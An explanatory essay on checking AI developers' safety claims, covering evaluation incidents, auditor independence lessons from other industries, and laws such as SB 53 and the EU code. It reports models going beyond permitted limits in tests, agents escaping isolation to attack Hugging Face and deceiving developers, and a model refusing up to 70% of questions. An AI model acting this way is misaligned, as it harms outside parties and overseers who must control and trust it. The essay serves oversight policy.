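The UK AI Security Institute was testing whether models could break into simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. It told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute later found 19 cases in which models went beyond the intended limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol using real outside accounts and services, and the other 17 involved another developer's models.

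Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to run a test offline and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

| Test | Who set it up | What was wrong with the set-up | Who found the problem |
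|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Unclear rules for using the internet | The institute, three days after the test began |
| Irregular | Irregular | An accidental internet connection | Irregular |
| OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Isolation that the agents could escape | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents |

OpenAI has some reason to emphasise its examiners' mistakes, but it shares responsibility because it allowed tests with reduced safeguards. It has promised to review how it assesses requests for such tests. Its own record was also worse, since it had let its tests resume after two alerts, while the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. But the institute took six days after detection to tell OpenAI, which published its account the next day.

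Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases in 2026 in which models reached real systems during tests run with or by outside parties. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. One examiner's mistake can therefore affect several companies, particularly when there are so few examiners.

A developer could have caught Irregular's mistake before the test by trying to reach an outside website from inside the supposedly isolated environment. That check would not have helped with the institute's test, where the connection was intentional. Someone needed to read that test's instructions and ask what a model might do that they did not forbid.

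The developer can make such checks without seeing the questions or the scoring, which it could use to prepare its model. Keeping the test secret is harder if the developer watches it run. OpenAI sometimes agrees not to record what evaluators send to its models. This protects the evaluators' private tasks, but it also leaves OpenAI without a log in which it might have noticed a model attacking a real website.

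### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The refusals limited its wrong answers but made it less useful.

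Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible, since it came from a competitor. Rivals also have the expertise that outside examiners often lack, and they don't depend on each other for fees. But each has a reason to find fault with the other's products, and perhaps a stronger reason to hold back criticism if it expects the same treatment in return.

Each company also knew its own models far better than the other's, so a difference in scores could reflect how well the testers had set up the test. Neither company examined the other's training data, internal monitoring or release decisions. An exchange that covered these would involve handing commercial secrets to a direct competitor, so it is unlikely to replace outside examiners.

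### Correcting a report and blocking it

Examiners make factual mistakes, and developers should have a chance to point them out before publication. For instance, the developer may be the only one who knows that an examiner tested an old version of a filter. A right to point out errors still leaves the examiner to decide what to print, whereas a right to block publication would let the developer decide whether the public sees anything.

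The contract extracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave OpenAI the second kind of right, requiring evaluators to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI said it used these reviews to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy, but the extracts did not limit its refusals to those grounds. OpenAI has since accepted narrower terms with Apollo that only let it request redactions.

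A developer can protect itself from an examiner's errors without having a veto over the report. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight models, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. An examiner could do the same with a developer's corrections, publishing the ones she rejected and her reasons so that readers could judge the disagreement. A fixed deadline for comments would prevent the developer from delaying the report by continuing to find small mistakes.

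Correcting an examiner's facts doesn't show whether the examiner is independent. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. A developer can truthfully disclose these arrangements and any of its former employees on the examiner's staff. But the developer would benefit from a lenient examiner, so it isn't the right judge of whether money or friendships have made the examiner too lenient. Someone else has to judge that, such as a public body that registers auditors.

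### Who checks the checker?

If an examiner needs checking, so does whoever checks her, and the chain has no obvious end. But it can be short if the people in it make different mistakes.

If a developer's staff and an outside examiner each miss 20% of safety failures, the staff will miss 200 out of 1,000. If the examiner's mistakes are independent of the staff's, she will catch 160 of those 200, so together they will miss only 40, or 4%. But if both rely on the same log, and the 200 failures aren't in it, she could miss all of them, leaving the joint miss rate at 20%.

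Most real cases will fall in between. When two checkers each miss a share *m* of failures, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Share of failures both miss | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 200 |

A third checker with the same 20% miss rate would reduce the share of problems that every checker misses from 4% to 0.8%, if all three checkers' errors were unrelated. If all three read the same incomplete log, they could still miss 20%. Developers that want more assurance should therefore look for a different source of evidence before hiring another firm to read the same documents.

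Aggarwal and Hu provide a real example of shared error. Of the 112 tasks known to be too strict, the judge from OpenAI missed seven and the judge from Anthropic missed 12. If their errors had been unrelated, they would both have missed the same task less than once on average (7 × 12 / 112 = 0.75). In fact, Anthropic's judge missed all seven tasks that OpenAI's missed. The two models came from competing companies but received the same instructions and material. Some of the seven tasks may also have been difficult for any judge, or wrongly labelled.

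The July attack shows the value of separate records, since Hugging Face noticed in its own systems what OpenAI had missed. The investigators from METR and Redwood were independent of OpenAI's staff, but the records they used and the model that read most of those records came from OpenAI.

One can also test a checker on cases with known answers, as Aggarwal and Hu did with their judges. Someone could plant 20 false entries in a copy of a developer's safety records and count how many an auditor finds. If she found 16, her estimated miss rate would be 20%, though with so few entries the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The developer shouldn't plant them, because it could make them obvious for an auditor it liked and very hard to find for one it wanted to discredit.

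## What do other industries show about self-regulation and paid auditors?

Nobody has measured how often auditors of AI developers pass a company that should fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured this for pollution auditors by sending a second team to repeat their readings. The factories hired and paid the auditors, who often reported false results. Most of the false reports disappeared when the researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and Boeing offer evidence on self-regulation, though all of them had better measures of danger than AI developers have.

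### Auditors who depend on the factories they inspect

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system that researchers studied, each plant hires a certified private firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The rules look strict, since an audit firm can serve the same plant for only three years in a row and the regulator can decertify it for an inaccurate report.

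Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants, most of them textile factories, into two groups of similar size. One group kept the usual system for two years, while the other had a reformed system with four parts:

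1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, it covered the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
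4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The shares below are calculated from the researchers' regression results and combine air and water pollutants.

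| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors had often cheated by reporting that particles in chimney smoke were just below the limit. Under the usual system, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors may have thought that a narrow pass would attract less attention than a very clean result. Some of this continued under the reformed system, where 39% of the auditors' readings were in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

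Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These same firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. An AI evaluator's honest report on one developer is therefore limited evidence that it will report honestly on another developer that hires it on different terms.

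Pollution also fell at the plants in the reformed group. About six months after the last audits, it was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut their pollution because they knew that the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, would now get more reliable reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once as a penalty. If it had not been willing to do this, more honest audits might have changed the reports without reducing pollution.

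### Why nobody can say which reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all four reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups, with fewer than 30 plants in each. The accuracy bonus began a year after the others, and Duflo and colleagues present some evidence that it helped. But by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

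The parts probably also depend on one another. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. A higher fee without back-checks may just make cheating more profitable. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the readings. Copying only the cheapest part of the package might therefore bring much less than a quarter of the benefit.

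AI could adopt the central pool most easily, since the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could run it. Random assignment would be harder, because AI has few evaluators and they specialise. Any of Gujarat's certified firms could measure the smoke from a textile factory, but a random draw in AI might send experts on the internals of neural networks to check whether a committee had approved a release. The clearinghouse could instead draw from a shortlist of examiners who were qualified for the job and had no conflict of interest.

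Back-checks would have to cover a larger share of audits in AI, because each evaluator would complete fewer of them. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one would be checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completed two large assessments a year and falsified both would face only a 36% chance of a back-check that year.

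Back-checks also depend on two competent people getting roughly the same answer. Chemists have a standard way to measure the particles in a chimney, but evaluators have no comparable way to measure whether a model is scheming. If two examiners disagreed about that, nobody would know whose pay to cut. Paying for agreement could encourage the first examiner to report what they expect the second to say. Paying for accuracy would work better on narrow questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a set of logs is complete or whether an examiner found errors that a third party planted.

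### A famous auditor and its largest clients

The audit firms in Gujarat were mostly obscure, but famous firms can also fail to audit carefully. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it had left off its books. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

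Records made public in the congressional investigations show that Andersen's partners had doubts about Enron. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep it as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained, Andersen took him off matters involving the company.

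Enron's executives also concealed information from Andersen, so the fees don't fully explain the failure. But Andersen still risked its reputation, which was worth far more than one client. The firm left the audit business within a year, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may conduct audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. It also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but the final law did not include this. Companies still pay their own auditors.

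AI developers could adopt the restriction on other services without waiting for agreement on how to measure AI risk. It would raise questions about some existing arrangements, such as Faculty's evaluation of Anthropic, which is a commercial partner of Faculty's owner. The oversight body would be harder to copy because its inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing standards, and AI auditing has few settled standards.

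### An industry code without penalties

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American public blamed the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

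The code contained over 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. It required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could technically achieve by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so during the programme's first decade.

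In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers above a certain size must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its part of the industry, and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than others like it. Without this adjustment, a large pesticide factory would look worse than a small paint factory, however well its managers ran it.

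Companies that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They may have wanted protection from criticism, or they may have had the most to learn from other members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped its members than that it had made them worse.

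They also compared the years before and after the code began. The table shows how much the annual rate of improvement in total toxic emissions rose after 1990, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusted for size, sector and other differences | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Each company against its own average | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants, with the same adjustments | 13.1 | 5.7 |
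| Each plant against its own average | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster after the code than before it. This conclusion fits the results for companies better than those for plants, where members' improvement did speed up. In all four comparisons, however, non-members' improvement sped up more.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. The association could have cited this as proof that Responsible Care worked, and someone without data on non-members would have struggled to dispute it.

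*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such codes can fail. Poor performers can join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members can adopt the code without carrying it out (moral hazard), and companies can benefit from a reputation that others worked to improve (free riding). The emissions data fit the first two explanations, but they also fit a more generous one that King and Lenox consider, in which the code drew attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve.

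The study has other limitations. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. They may also have improved in ways the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents. The main comparisons of companies explained less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions often fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

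The industry later made the code stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal government report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King and Lenox's research directly helped improve the programme. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, calls the code's later mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable, and thinks other industries had fallen behind. These changes made it easier to check whether companies followed the code, but they are not evidence that pollution fell faster.

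AI safety frameworks have the same weakness as the original code, because they describe steps but largely let each developer decide what result is good enough. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much better than other companies on the White House commitments, but those scores mostly measured disclosure. Outsiders have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory for checking whether membership makes models safer.

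Governments could create part of one by requiring every frontier developer to report the same few figures, such as the share of internal agent runs that its monitors covered and the number of days it took to disclose each incident. Outsiders could then see whether the companies that make a promise behave differently from those that don't. The figures would not measure catastrophic risk, and because AI has perhaps a dozen leading developers, they could not support a statistical study as large as the one on chemicals.

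### Regular inspections and explicit threats

King and Lenox suggest that an industry code may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge its members. Research on air pollution partly supports this, though its findings about threats complicate the idea.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when committing to such self-policing improved compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through on the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

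Explicit threats may not have helped as surveillance did because managers who act under a threat do the least that will satisfy the regulator, whereas those who volunteer feel some responsibility for the result. The companies a regulator has to threaten may also have been less willing from the start. Regulators do not choose whom to inspect or threaten at random, so these explanations are hard to separate, even with statistical adjustments.

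Neither explanation is a reason to give up penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Regular inspections of every company, with known penalties for violations, would fit their results better than waiting until something goes wrong and then demanding promises.

AI developers have had little of this surveillance, because the UK and US government institutes test models only when developers agree. The finding about poor compliers also applies to xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had committed it to share. A new voluntary promise from a company with that record deserves less weight than one from a company that has kept its promises. Enforced self-regulation, in which the state requires companies to write their own rules and checks them, could supply the missing surveillance.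 An AI inspector would still have a harder job than an air pollution inspector, who can usually check a plant against a permit listing what it may emit.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The best case for an industry body comes from nuclear power. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and discusses the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company is embarrassed in front of peers who understand what it did wrong.

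In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators had a strong reason to take its inspections seriously, since a disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them. King and Lenox note that chemical companies also shared a reputation, but that nuclear power had fewer companies and government regulation limited the competition between them.

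Nuclear operators also had a powerful regulator. When INPO could not get a company to improve, it could tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice revealed its assessment to the commission. The commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually rely on peer pressure because everyone knew the commission could step in.

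Rees had no comparable group of American plants outside INPO, and the commission tightened its own rules after the accident. His evidence therefore can't separate the effect of peer inspection from that of stricter regulation, but it suggests that the two can work together.

Peer inspection would suit AI in some respects. There are few frontier developers, they hold much of the expertise, and a disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But they compete much more fiercely than regulated electricity companies did, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The Frontier Model Forum might start with security against the theft of model weights, because inspectors could examine access controls without seeing how a company trains its models. For INPO's method to work as it did in nuclear power, the Forum would also need a regulator it could report a member to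 if that member refused to fix a serious weakness.

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages candour but gives the public little to check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly made up for this by employing its own inspectors and publishing their findings. If AI developers adopted confidential peer inspection without public inspection, outsiders would again have to take the industry's word about itself.

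### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

US aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some certification work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work. The system uses the engineers who know an aircraft best, and the FAA would need far more staff without it. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

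The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from one faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the result, but none reported it to the agency.

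The committee also obtained a Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many evidently knew that their two roles conflicted and were unsure that anyone would protect them.

In October 2019, a separate review by an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, but information about the change did not reach everyone at the FAA who needed it.

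Having civil servants do all the work would not have solved every problem, because the House committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA and its predecessors relied on delegation, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gives the FAA a say in which employees may represent it, prohibits managers from interfering with their work, and protects their right to speak directly to the agency. It also limits the delegation of work on critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities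 for retaliation but not eliminated them.

Governments with few AI specialists may be tempted by a similar arrangement, in which a developer's safety staff certify its models for a regulator. Those staff would have an even harder job than Boeing's engineers. Aviation has agreed categories of failure and numerical limits on the probability of the worst ones, so an engineer who objects can point to a requirement that the design does not meet. An AI safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have only her own judgement to cite when a manager wants to launch it on schedule.

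The right to speak directly to the regulator would transfer well to AI, because it doesn't depend on any measure of risk. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which restrict its conversations with employees, are much weaker. The FAA's review of assumptions is also a useful precedent, and it fits the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS had become more powerful, and the FAA needed someone responsible for making sure it was informed.

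## Can law make a developer's promise checkable and enforceable?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework. The law, SB 53, lets the developer decide how demanding the framework is and doesn't require an outside audit. When California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the title page of its complaint cited two much older laws instead, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances.

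A state can punish a broken promise only if the promise was specific and someone can get the records that show what the company did. Lawyers worked on this problem in other industries long before AI companies began writing safety frameworks.

### How enforced self-regulation works

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982, in an article on corporate crime. Government inspectors visit rarely and know less about a factory than the people who run it. A company's own inspectors know far more, but managers can ignore them. Braithwaite wanted to use the company's expertise and give its inspectors legal backing. For a developer that tests AI agents, his scheme would work like this:

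1. The law requires the company to write rules suited to its own work. The developer might write that a monitor must read the reasoning of every agent it tests with internet tools.
2. A government agency hears from outside groups, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak.
3. An inspection group inside the company checks whether staff follow the rules.
4. If managers overrule this group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
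5. Government inspectors check that the internal group is independent, competent and tough enough.
6. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote the rule.

US coal mines already use part of this scheme. Each operator writes a plan for supporting the roof of its mine, a federal official must approve it, and inspectors can penalise the operator for departing from it. One detailed national rule would suit few mines because the rock varies. AI developers probably differ less than mines do, but their methods change quickly, and a company can rewrite its own rule much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

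AI developers most clearly lack the fourth step. Managers can now tell a safety researcher who objects to a launch that the decision belongs to someone more senior. If the law required her director to report the disagreement, managers would have to consider how they would explain their decision to the agency. Boeing's authorised employees had no such protection in practice, and none of those who knew about the alarming simulator test reported it to the regulator.

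In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and Braithwaite added a theory of punishment, in which regulators should begin with persuasion and, if a company keeps resisting, move up through warnings, fines and prosecution to revoking its licence. They argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can use the harshest penalty. The nuclear industry's peer inspectors relied on a regulator that could close a plant. An American AI developer doesn't need a licence to train or release a model, so no US agency can threaten to revoke one.

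### Capture and box-ticking

Braithwaite acknowledged that his scheme could worsen regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who negotiate a separate rulebook with each company will spend a lot of time with its staff and may start to share its view of what is reasonable. The danger is greater in AI because the companies employ most of the experts, and an official who understands frontier models could probably earn far more at a developer.

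Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to bring in public interest groups as a third party, with the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the power to take a company to court themselves. If one group became too friendly with the industry, another could compete for its place. In AI, this would give an organisation like METR legal rights to information it now has to negotiate for. It would also give more people access to commercial secrets and dangerous details, so the law would have to limit what the groups could publish.

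The other main objection is that companies will follow the procedure without achieving its purpose. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct, and that companies could use them mainly to look responsible and limit their liability. An AI developer could set up a large inspection group with an impressive manual but keep it from examining anything important.

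Braithwaite replied that government inspectors should judge the internal group by what it does. They would check how many violations it had found and whether the company had disciplined anyone. This is better than reading the manual, but a group that knows inspectors are counting violations could report trivial ones to raise its total. Inspectors would get better evidence by running their own tests, such as switching off a monitor without warning and timing how long the internal group takes to notice.

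A regulator could also ignore procedures and judge companies by results. Bonta took roughly this position on ChatGPT and children. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). "We're interested in the outcome." This approach works reasonably well when harms are frequent enough to count and small enough to recover from, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the first clear result would come too late.

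Braithwaite discussed another objection, that approving a separate rulebook for every company would be very expensive in an industry with thousands of firms. This is much less of a problem in AI, which has few leading developers. The agency would mainly need enough skilled staff to recognise a weak rule.

### How the current rules compare

The table measures the main arrangements against Braithwaite's scheme. Other bills would add outside auditors.

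| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What they may see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's scheme | The company, with the agency's approval | Internal inspectors, whom the agency audits | Company records | Prosecution |
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | The developer | The attorney general; no outside audit required | Published framework and model reports; confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risk; more by subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation |
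| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, following the code's requirements | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | The framework and a report on each model; the Office can demand documents and test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the model may have to leave the market |
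| White House Accord (September 2026) | The developer | An outside auditor or evaluator | What the company agrees to show | No legal penalty |

SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach topics such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risk from models they use only internally. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

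No agency approves the framework, which is the biggest difference from Braithwaite's scheme. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors can comply as long as it describes that use accurately. It can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This publication requirement largely settles which version counts, and it would have made it illegal to weaken a framework without telling the public. But a developer could apparently change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

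SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law gives them a right to report, whereas Braithwaite wanted a duty to report. The list doesn't include embedded evaluators, so an OpenAI employee would be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than to Apollo.

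The EU's arrangement is the closest to enforced self-regulation. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance with the act another way. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026. But a developer doesn't need the Office's approval of its framework before releasing a model, and the code doesn't require internal inspectors to report managers who overrule them.

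The code generally requires outside evaluation of these models, but a developer can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched for qualified independent evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. There are so few evaluators that an honest developer might well find none available, but a developer could also avoid evaluation deliberately by announcing its call during their busiest month of the year.

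Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If these audits cover what a developer did as well as what it wrote, they could fill the largest gap in California's law. An annual audit would still be slow for a company that releases several models a year, so the auditor would also have to examine models released and retired between audits.

Under the original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, the attorney general would authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over harm from its model. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but if they could choose their certifier, they would have the same power over it that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. AB 1405, a companion bill introduced the same year, would create a public register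 of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make incompetent auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

There is no equivalent federal law. According to Reuters, members of Congress were still debating AI regulation in mid-November 2026, and some were proposing a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. In the meantime, the federal government has the Accord, which Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* as a self-regulatory framework that companies had only begun to adopt when California and the Federal Trade Commission were stepping up their investigations.

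The Accord has no penalties of its own, but the promises in it can still have legal consequences. Consumer protection laws generally forbid companies to mislead the public about what they do. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had examined its safety controls when none had, a state could sue over the false statement even though the promise was voluntary.

### Promises too vague to break

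Suppose one developer says it has "robust monitoring" and another says that its monitors read the reasoning of every agent it tests with internet tools. If both leave half of their tests with internet tools unmonitored, the second has clearly broken its promise, but the first can argue that monitoring half the tests is robust. US courts often treat such vague boasts as "puffery", too indefinite to deceive anyone.

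This gives lawyers a reason to remove the details that would make a promise useful. SB 53 may strengthen that reason, because it penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, companies often wrote that they "may" take a step. A company that says it "may" hire an outside auditor keeps its word even if it never hires one.

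Vague wording also has legitimate uses. Nobody knew in 2023 what the best test for a scheming model would be in 2026, so a legislature that had chosen one would probably have chosen badly. Braithwaite's scheme handles this by keeping the law general and making the company's own rules specific. The law can require "adequate" monitoring, as long as the company must define "adequate" in writing, the agency approves the definition, and the company faces a penalty for falling short of it. SB 53 includes the written definition and the penalty but not the agency's approval.

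A precise definition can still exclude the events that matter. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

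On that wording, hundreds of agents could break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might still have had to report it because of the agents' deception, but its lawyers could reasonably have argued otherwise. The EU code is stricter here. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models, whether or not anyone is hurt.

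Penalties can be too weak even when the wording is clear. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes, so it wouldn't deter that developer from much. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million. The fine matters less if bad publicity is the main punishment, but a company can survive bad publicity if its customers don't care how it tests its models.

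### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC (the company it controls) and 100 unnamed parties that the state may identify later. According to Reuters, it was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, which remain unproved.

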